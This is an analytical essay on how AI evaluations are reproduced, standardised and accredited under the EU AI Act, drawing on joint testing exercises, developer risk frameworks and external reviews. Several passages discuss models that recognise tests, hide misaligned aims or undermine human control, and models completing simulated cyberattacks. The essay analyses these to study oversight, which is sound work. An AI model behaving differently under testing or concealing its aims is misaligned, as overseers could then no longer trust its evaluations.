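The last two designs use the same number of questions, but only the one with four laboratories can average out differences in how laboratories test. Averaging does not remove an error that all four share, such as one from the same faulty grader.

### The joint testing exercises

The closest equivalent in AI is a pilot by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), now called NAAIMES. Institutes from Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. The table gives each institute's scores in per cent and the standard deviation between the three institutes, calculated from those scores.

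| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K), at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| School maths, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

A spread of 3 points is therefore realistic, although three laboratories are too few to estimate it well. The British and American teams reported margins of error of about half a point for the maths test, far less than the initial gap of 6.5 points between Singapore and the United States. When the teams shared their code, they found they had set different limits on the length of the model's responses and extracted the final answers differently.

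The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. None of the teams had made a mistake, but a standard would have to specify how much of this kind of help is appropriate.

The network's second exercise covered safety in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The main results come from a single run per language, so they provide little evidence of differences between laboratories.

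The exercise exposed a problem of validity. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone misuse a work by the poet T. S. Eliot. The Canadian reviewers noted that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer improper there. A refusal would therefore have been a fault in Canada, even though it would have earned credit where the work was still protected. European assessors could have the same problem with any test that depends on national law.

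The third exercise tested agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking skills. For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams first ran a common baseline on two models. Each team then varied different settings, such as the prompt or the tools. This is a good way to learn which settings matter, but it is not an ISO 5725 study, in which all the laboratories would have repeated the same method.

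### Why results differ

Researchers have measured several sources of disagreement separately. The table uses figures from Seah and colleagues, from OpenAI's audit, and from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on easy questions.

| Source of disagreement | Measured effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Extra instructions to reason lowered one model's success rate from 67.5% to 62.0% | Seah and colleagues |
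| Random sampling | In ten attempts with the same settings, one model sometimes solved and sometimes failed 45 of 79 tasks | Seah and colleagues |
| Tools | Without its tool for running Python code, one model generated 13 times as much extra text, and its success rate fell slightly | Seah and colleagues |
| Automated graders | Graders and people disagreed on 15% to 41% of pass-or-fail verdicts, depending on grader and language | Seah and colleagues |
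| Faults in the test environment | Signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of another's | Seah and colleagues |
| Model version | 7.7 points between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Kelly and colleagues |
| Questions seen in training | GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems thought to be almost impossible | OpenAI |

Some of these effects may be smaller than they look, because when Seah and colleagues analysed all the variations together, neither the prompt nor the tools had a statistically significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one model but not the other. As the researchers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, that model's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39 per cent. A standard that fixed a single temperature could therefore favour one provider's model over another's.

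Automated graders, which are usually language models, are a more consistent problem. In both exercises they tended to be more lenient than people. In the multilingual tests, they disagreed with people most often in Japanese, on 18.9 per cent of responses. They often accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In the tests of agents, one grader detected that an agent had started a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal.

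A shared grader can hide this kind of error. If 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers are acceptable and a lenient grader also accepts a quarter of the unacceptable ones, all laboratories that use it will agree on a score of about 85 per cent, which is five points too high. Human graders are an imperfect benchmark too, since those in the third exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

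Some of the technical faults were simple. The instructions for one hacking task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. A reader who saw only the score would have attributed these failures to the model.

Silent updates, in which a provider changes a model without announcing it, are the least well measured of these sources, and none of these studies isolated their effect. Kelly and colleagues left out one Google model because they knew that Google had withdrawn it and was sending requests to its successor by the time they ran their tests. If a provider made an unannounced change as large as the one from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, two laboratories that tested what they thought was the same model a month apart could differ by almost eight points. Most silent updates are probably smaller, since Anthropic released those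 two as separate versions.

### Right once or right every time

An average score can also hide how reliable a system is. The 544 questions in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark form 136 groups, each with one original question and three close variants. A typical task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. At least three-quarters of people had answered the original question in each group correctly. Each model answered every question six times.

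The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a group of four questions, with four tries per question. This measure is strict. If a model answers one question correctly five times out of six, only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those answers leave out the wrong one. Its score for that question is therefore one-third, and its score for the whole group cannot be higher.

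The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8 per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra best at 92.4 per cent. If its errors had been spread at random, its single-try score of 97.8 per cent would have meant answering only about 70 per cent of questions correctly on all 16 tries (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it answered correctly only some of the time.

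An assessor can find unstable answers by repeating the test, but a question that the system always gets wrong will give the same result each time. Finding such errors takes more varied questions.

The choice between the two measures can also decide which systems pass. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 per cent on single tries, so both it and GPT-6.2 Astra would meet a threshold of 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 63.0 per cent on the stricter measure, so only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass. Article 15 requires consistency, which is a reason to measure it directly. But a committee would have to decide how many tries to require, because any system that sometimes makes mistakes will fail if the number is high enough.

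Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so the results do not measure how often these models fail in everyday use. Errors in interpreting images also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, so a text-only chatbot would probably do better.

### How far the remedies go

Reporting uncertainty is the easiest improvement. Bean and colleagues recommend it for all main scores, and it would stop buyers from treating a difference of half a point as real. Repeating a test also helps, though Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and hardly changed after that. But a laboratory working alone can't measure how much it differs from others, as the narrow British and American margins in the pilot show. A standards committee would have to organise a trial with several laboratories and publish the variance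 between them with the method.

Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply a fixed, packaged test environment in which others can rerun the tests and record any changes. Epoch AI already runs SWE-bench Verified in a sealed environment without internet access, and deletes the later project history so that a model cannot look up the human fix. Even so, it uses only 484 of the 500 problems because the others do not run reliably on its computers, and some developers have used 477 or 489. When Epoch AI upgraded its set-up in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to retest important models.

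A shared environment would have prevented most of the initial disagreement over school maths in the pilot, but it would also have given every laboratory the same wrong file name in the hacking task. If the provider supplies the environment, it can choose settings that suit its own system, so an assessor should run some tests with other settings.

Keeping questions private protects a test against contamination. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and withheld 432. The public part matches the full benchmark closely (a rank correlation of 0.97), so it gives outsiders a good idea of the hidden part. But they cannot check the hidden questions for errors, which is also a problem with NIST's AITE programme. OpenAI's engineers found the flaws in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tests, and Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after their own quality check.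 Hidden tests therefore need independent reviewers with full access. They also need a neutral owner if a legal verdict depends on them, whereas Google staff hold Kelly and colleagues' questions and use them to rank Google's models against competitors'.

Laboratories in other fields also test reference materials, samples whose true value they already know. An AI laboratory could do the same with a frozen copy of an open model. If other laboratories had agreed that the model scores about 96 per cent on a maths test and a new laboratory got 90, it would know to look for a fault before testing a customer's product. Llama 3.1 405B played almost this role in the pilot. The check would work less well for products that differ from the reference model, since a grader that is accurate for one model's style of answer may misjudge another's. The pilot's participants also warned that differences in hardware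 or the use of a compressed model can affect results, so the laboratories would have to run the reference model in the same way.

Bisconti and Galisai's most fundamental proposal is to change what reproducibility means for AI. A measured property, such as the share of correct answers, should stay within stated limits when conditions vary in a controlled way, but the outputs need not be identical. A laboratory would first fix the settings and software versions to get a baseline, then change the prompts or the hardware and measure how much the result changes.

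This definition is more realistic, and it fits the way ISO 5725 treats variation as something to measure. Its weakness is that the average can stay stable while individual answers change. A bank's chatbot might answer 80 per cent of questions correctly every day, but give the same customer the right fee on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday. To address this, a standard could set limits for both the average and the share of questions that the system answers correctly every time.

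## General-purpose models and agents

Laboratories can't repeat a measurement until someone has decided what to measure, and nobody has fully decided this for general-purpose AI models. The AI Act uses this term for models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many kinds of system.

The recruitment tool has one intended purpose, shortlisting applicants, so two assessors can at least debate its recall and precision. The language model inside the tool may also translate contracts and write software, so its developer has no single purpose against which to judge whether a score of 80 per cent is good enough.

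A model's abilities also change when developers retrain it or connect it to new tools. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that a model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two models had completed an attack on the hardest network AISI had built. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones could therefore stop working within months.

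The worst harms are usually too rare to measure by sampling. If an authority accepted a catastrophic action in one task per million, a laboratory would need about three million consecutive tasks without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model stays below that rate (0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05). The result would be valid only if the model behaved in tests as it does elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of Claude assesses its own models, lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Assessors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as what a model can do and what would stop it from causing damage.

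### A code in place of a standard

Nannini and colleagues explain that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the Act regulates the product and the model separately. The vendor of the recruitment tool is responsible for the tool, and the developer of the language model is responsible for the model. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", a category that mainly covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but no recognised standard supplies such protocols yet.

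Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the European Commission's requests to the standards bodies may also cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. But the Commission's 2025 request covered only high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November 2025 that the Commission wanted to try out a code of practice before starting on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council required the Commission to request more standards "without undue delay", but this duty also concerns high-risk systems, and how providers can comply with the Act and other product laws together. The Commission had apparently made no request for general-purpose models by early December 2026.

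The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills the gap for now. Its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. It settles some of what an assessor needs and leaves the rest to the developer:

| What an assessor needs | What the Code settles | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Four risks to assess in every case: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks are relevant |
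| Metric | Nothing specific | What to count |
| Test method | Evaluations must be state of the art, valid and reproducible, and include open-ended testing | Which tests to run, from question sets to trials with people |
| Acceptance threshold | Risk levels must be measurable, with a safety margin | The levels and the margin |
| Evidence | A written framework and a report on each model for the Commission's AI Office | Whether to express the risk in numbers or in words |

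The Code also requires evaluators to try hard to bring out a model's full abilities, because a half-hearted test would make the model look safer than it is. This requirement constrains evaluators, and the AI Office can ask what they tried. But the exercises with several laboratories showed that evaluators differ in how much help they give a model, and the Code does not specify how much they should give.

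The Code is voluntary, but until a harmonised standard exists, developers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not sign it must show the European Commission another adequate way to comply. Signing does not shift the burden of proof, because the Commission describes the presumption of conformity as "unique to harmonised standards". Two developers can both follow the Code and still define a dangerous level of cyber ability so differently that nobody can compare their results.

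The gap also affects products built on these models. Since July 2026, the Act has required a high-risk system's provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If a company turns someone else's general chatbot into a recruitment tool, the chatbot's original provider must share documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be converted to high-risk use. Such an exclusion in the terms of use could leave the new provider with little evidence to show an assessor.

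### OpenAI's "Critical" level and the British test

The largest developers had safety frameworks before the Code. In its framework, a developer defines levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards it will apply at each. An outside assessor judging one of these developers' models often has no criteria except the developer's own.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened".

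OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra, and increased its testing of safeguards. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the level. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also assessed the model against a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI's decision rule in August was cautious, since the company acted before it had proof that the model was above the threshold, but it had chosen both the rule and the threshold itself.

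In November, AISI tested a pre-release version of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, says the aim was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a way into a network where none was deliberately planted. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were "Critical".

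The table compares the test with the wording of OpenAI's definition.

| Wording | What the test provided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Without human intervention | The models worked unaided | Little |
| Hardened targets | A network with strong controls, whose design the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed | Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start |
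| Novel strategies | No planted route; the models ran experiments and built their own tools | How new a strategy has to be |
| Many real-world critical systems | One simulated company network | Whether the models would succeed against many real ones |

So the test is mostly relevant to the second part of the definition. Twelve successes in 12 independent runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network. More runs would raise that figure, but AISI would need to test the model on a sample of networks to learn how it performs on others. This network took five months to build.

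The "Critical" label looks less certain on another evaluator's scale. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates for the model of 63 per cent on "Easy" challenges, 30 per cent on "Medium" and 39 per cent on "Hard". Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved an "Elite" challenge. An assessor who thought a "Critical" model should solve at least some elite challenges would have reached a different verdict from AISI's. Irregular's scale has its own problem, because GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either the sample was small, or a challenge's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

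AISI could conclude with some confidence that the Astra models had an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked, and that this ability was enough to break into a fairly well-protected network. It could not establish that OpenAI had set the threshold for "critical" in the right place, or that another developer would use the word for the same performance, since each company writes its own definition.

The result is also not an assessment of the product that customers use, because the models' cyber safeguards were off, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes. OpenAI had decided in September that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. One piece of evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement gives no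 pass mark for this test.

### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

Anthropic's August 2026 report addresses the harder question of whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend (misalignment). Anthropic rated this risk "low" for models up to mid-July, compared with "very low" in February, but acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. If the company has difficulty choosing between the two ratings, an outside assessor will too.

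The report is a kind of assurance case, with eight main claims about misalignment. The third claim is that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. Each narrower claim supports only a judgment of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

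The combined strength of four moderate arguments against misalignment depends on how independent they are. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model is misaligned and thinks each argument cuts those odds to a third. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2 per cent. If all four fail whenever a model is good at hiding its aims, they may be worth only one argument, and the probability is 25 per cent. These figures are invented, but two careful assessors could differ by this much while agreeing on every test result.

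METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

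The two halves of this verdict are compatible, but the decision they support depends on who has the burden of proof. The report would fail if a developer had to prove that its models were safe enough, whereas METR's best guess would favour Anthropic if an authority had to prove that they were dangerous. No law or standard specifies who has the burden of proof for such a report, or what probability of catastrophe counts as "low". One reader may take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 100,000.

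METR could therefore identify weak steps in the argument and explain what its agreement depended on. This is useful because a judgement based on a model's limited abilities no longer holds once those abilities improve. But METR could not declare that Anthropic had failed an assessment, because there was no agreed level of evidence. The review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

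A written threshold can still leave an assessment uncertain. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. In an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk. Anthropic changed the threshold between the two reports, so comparing their conclusions alone does not show whether the risk has grown.

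### Testing before release in the United States

The US government has become involved before models are released, but with less public explanation. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

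*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The order creates no legal licence, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to treat the government's approval as a condition of release. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November.

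There is some justification for keeping the test questions secret, since secrecy guards against contamination and tests of weapons knowledge may themselves contain dangerous information. These reasons are weaker for withholding the properties tested, the threshold and the consequences of a poor result. Without these details, a developer cannot prepare, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats two similar models alike. A European developer at least knows which four risks it has to assess, although it must choose the thresholds itself.

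### Agents and the European drafts

Agents add a further difficulty, because an assessor has to judge what they do as well as what they write. The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues consider this deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their internal design. An agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds is usually not high-risk, but it may become high-risk if it also feeds into credit decisions. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates, arranges interviews and drafts rejection emails is high-risk from the start.

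For this reason, Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. An assessor could check this list against the agent's logs without deciding how accurate the agent should be.

The European drafts cover agents only under general topics. The draft on risk management requires the provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is. Those on logging, transparency and human oversight must cover systems that take many steps between human checks. The cybersecurity draft addresses the risks of connecting a model to tools and where to enforce limits on its access. Nannini and colleagues argue that these limits belong outside the language model. For example, if the recruitment agent must not send rejections without approval, the email system should block unapproved ones, because the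 agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt. An assessor can test such a limit fairly easily.

Accuracy is harder to assess because a provider could declare it per step or per application. If the recruitment agent takes 20 steps to process an application and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it completes only about 82 per cent of applications without a mistake (0.99²⁰), assuming errors are independent and the agent does not correct them. Both figures also count a badly formatted calendar entry and a rejection sent to the wrong person as equal errors.

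The Future Society, an AI policy research organisation, has predicted that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This is a demanding test, since few standards fully address any risk. Nannini and colleagues quote the prediction and give some grounds for it. Security researchers had published systematic surveys of attacks on agents, but too late for the cybersecurity draft that Nannini and colleagues examined, and the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance on agents by early 2026. The criticism predates the drafts that went to public enquiry in May, so the final standards may do better.

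Nannini and colleagues reach a more specific conclusion about behavioural drift, a change in how a system behaves while it is in use. The recruitment agent might, for example, keep notes on which candidates recruiters accept and gradually begin to favour graduates of two universities, even though nobody has installed a new version. Under the Act, a change that the provider foresaw and documented in the original assessment is acceptable, but a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If the provider can reconstruct what changed and when, it can work out which of the two has happened. Otherwise, it cannot show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed.

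They therefore conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements" of the Act. The argument is convincing, but it does not show that agents in general cannot comply. A provider could clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, keep dated copies of it, or limit in advance what the agent may learn. The conclusion is also a legal analysis based on the Act and on working drafts from January 2026, not a ruling by an authority or a court.

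The assessment depends largely on how the assessor interprets "untraceable". The provider might have a complete log of the agent's actions and notes but be unable to explain why one candidate's ranking fell. One assessor might accept the log as a sufficient trace, while another might want to know the cause. The logging standard could settle this by specifying which records a provider must keep and what an assessor should be able to reconstruct from them.

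### Flexible practice or formal standards

The main argument for codes and company frameworks is that they are faster to write than formal standards. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the Zero Energy network to last "a lot longer", but the Astra models solved it on their first attempt. A formal standard built around that network would have taken years to write and been obsolete the first time it was used. The Code took less than a year, and the Commission can learn from how developers apply it before asking a committee to write a more permanent standard.

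Researchers may also not yet know enough to write a good standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can do well on alignment benchmarks because it learned to do so in training. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing evidence, so that other companies can try the same methods and independent scientists can form their own views.

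Critics reply that the company under assessment is the one that gets to use this flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over the third version of Anthropic's framework. Nathan Calvin objected that the company had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary flexibility. He has a point, because a company may discover that it set a threshold badly. But the provider of a high-risk system has to fix its threshold before the test, and it is odd to give more freedom to developers whose models could do greater harm.

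Cotra also expects that reducing the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level will require shared technical standards, which authorities would enforce across the industry and internationally. She objects to setting those standards before the science improves. Some parts of a standard could come earlier. A committee could define a common format for reporting evaluations, including the tools and the amount of help each model received. It could also require a developer that changes a threshold to report its results against both the old and the new one. Readers could then see whether a model had become safer or the threshold had moved, though neither rule would determine how much risk is acceptable.

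Commercial secrecy is a practical obstacle to the plan to collect evidence first. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other scientists would have had good reason to examine it.

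When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, answered that the redacted information could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but declined to give the MPs the full report. A standards committee is unlikely to see more, because its members would include Anthropic's competitors.

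## Who is competent to assess

METR's reviews of Anthropic matter because people in the field respect its work, but no official body has confirmed that METR is competent to conduct them. In established fields, assessors must have someone else check their competence against standards written for that purpose.

### How accreditation works

If the vendor of the recruitment tool hires a certifier to audit its AI management system, an accreditation body oversees the certifier. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's procedures, watches its auditors at work and can withdraw its accreditation. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. The national bodies have no accreditor above them, so they evaluate one another.

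*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relevant standards belong to the ISO/IEC 17000 series and differ according to what the assessor does. All four researchers work for Germany's accreditation body.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main demands | What accreditation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Keep audits separate from consultancy; return every year after the first audit | Whether the certifier can judge a technical system |
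| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | Meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and use auditors who know about AI | Whether any particular AI system works |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Evaluate the product against set requirements; let someone else take the final decision | Whether the requirements are strict enough |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Validate methods, estimate uncertainty, compare results with other laboratories | Whether the test measures what matters to the buyer |
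| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Use impartial inspectors qualified to make professional judgements | Whether two inspectors would agree |

ISO/IEC 17025 addresses several of the problems that appeared in the joint testing exercises. Laboratories must validate any method they design. If they declare a pass or a fail, they must agree on the decision rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. They must also evaluate the uncertainty of their results, including uncertainty from their own choices, such as who counted as a suitable applicant.

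ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Previously, a certifier could meet the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and still audit an AI company with people who had spent their careers on factory quality systems. Those auditors might not notice that a test set overlapped with the training data, even if they could spot a missing signature.

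A laboratory accredited to measure lead in toys cannot cite that accreditation as evidence that it is competent to test classifiers. An accreditation body can check whether a laboratory follows a test method only if such a method exists.

### Judging a system and its provider together

Certification schemes usually cover a person, a product or a management system. A certified auditor has passed an examination, a certified toy has met a product standard, and a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a working management system. A notified body that assesses a high-risk AI system under Annex VII of the AI Act has to judge both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documentation, and then continue to monitor the quality management.

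Jacobs and colleagues give a good reason for combining product assessment with an audit of the provider's management system. A one-off examination of a product establishes little if the system keeps learning or if nobody can predict its behaviour from its design. For example, a system may become more biased over time if it is trained on users' reactions to its outputs. The assessor therefore needs to know how the provider would notice and respond to such a change. But an auditor accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 has not shown that they can assess the AI system itself.

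The European network of accreditation bodies recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII assessments because they involve "more than just a QMS [quality management system] audit". The recommendation is not binding, and Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor the member states have prescribed a standard for the bodies that carry out these assessments. For some products, such as certain machinery and radio equipment, the network instead recommends ISO/IEC 17021-1 with extra requirements on product knowledge. Jacobs and colleagues consider both approaches adequate. They have professional experience in this area, but also a stake in the conclusion because their employer grants these accreditations.

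They were more worried about AI inside regulated products, where the assessment follows older product laws. Some of those laws let a notified body examine a product without auditing the company behind it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have added the audit but removed the requirement to assess the technical documentation, so in some cases the body could have approved a product without examining the AI. The final text, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, requires both the audit and the documentation assessment.

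The draft standards also depend on one another. Nannini and colleagues call them "a dependency graph, not a checklist", and say that a provider that follows only one has not done enough. An assessor therefore needs to understand risk management, data, bias, cybersecurity and testing, or lead a team that does.

The European standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, should help here, but it was still in development in July 2026. The Commission asked for procedures for assessing AI systems and providers' quality management systems, and for competence criteria for the assessors, all suited to both self-assessment by providers and assessment by outside bodies.

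Two notified bodies can both hold ISO/IEC 17065 accreditation and still examine the same facial recognition software very differently. One might have a software engineer read the documentation for two days, while the other hires a laboratory to repeat the provider's tests on new faces. Accreditation confirms that each body has qualified staff and impartial procedures, but it does not determine how thorough the examination should be.

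### A shortage of notified bodies

A body may assess only the types of AI system that its designation covers, according to *Annex XIV*, a list of codes that the July 2026 amendments added to the Act. Probably few bodies, and perhaps none, had been designated by the end of 2026. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote after the deal on the amendments that designation could start only once the EU and the member states had adopted further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the first products before the requirements apply to medical devices on 2 August 2028.

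Notified bodies also need a national notifying authority to designate them. By the Future of Life Institute's count of 17 June 2026, nine member states had named both their notifying authorities and their market surveillance authorities. Twelve had named some of them, and six had named none.

Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned of a shortage of assessors that could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. Team-NB has an interest in the matter, since its members would gain from a simpler route to designation. But if the procedures did not yet exist, it would be hard to attribute the slow start to a lack of willing applicants.

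The July 2026 amendments simplify the procedure. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can submit a single application and go through a single assessment. If it already holds designations under several of these laws, it needs to apply only once for the AI Act. The simplification applies only where the product law also provides for it.

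Existing notified bodies may temporarily assess the AI in the products they already cover, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence against specified parts of the AI Act. One of those parts requires permanent access to staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI, so a body with expertise in pacemakers but not machine learning should not qualify. The existing bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

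Late standards make the shortage worse. Manufacturers of some machines and toys may normally skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, they may do so only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for the system. With the standards available at the end of 2026, all of these manufacturers would need a notified body and would have to compete for the same few assessors.

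The amendments also change who the notified body works for in a small group of cases. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to a notified body. The notified body then acts on the Commission's behalf, although the provider still pays for the work. Normally, a notified body has a contract with the provider it assesses, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement.

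### When the provider is the assessor

Most providers of the listed high-risk uses, including the vendor of the recruitment tool, assess themselves. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this procedure, set out in Annex VI, includes nothing equivalent to a notified body's continuing surveillance. The vendor has to monitor the tool after sale, but no outsider regularly checks whether it does.

The vendor's assessor does not need accreditation either. Some other EU product laws let a manufacturer use its own testing department only if that department is accredited, which gives the manufacturer's engineers some independence from its sales team. Under the AI Act, the developer who built the recruitment tool could also write the assessment. EN 18286 helps a little because it requires the provider to ensure its staff are competent, but the provider decides what competence means for each role.

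If the standards on accuracy and conformity assessment are also missing, the vendor chooses both the test and who applies it. It can pay an accredited laboratory to measure the tool's recall, which makes the figure more credible, but the vendor still sets the pass mark.

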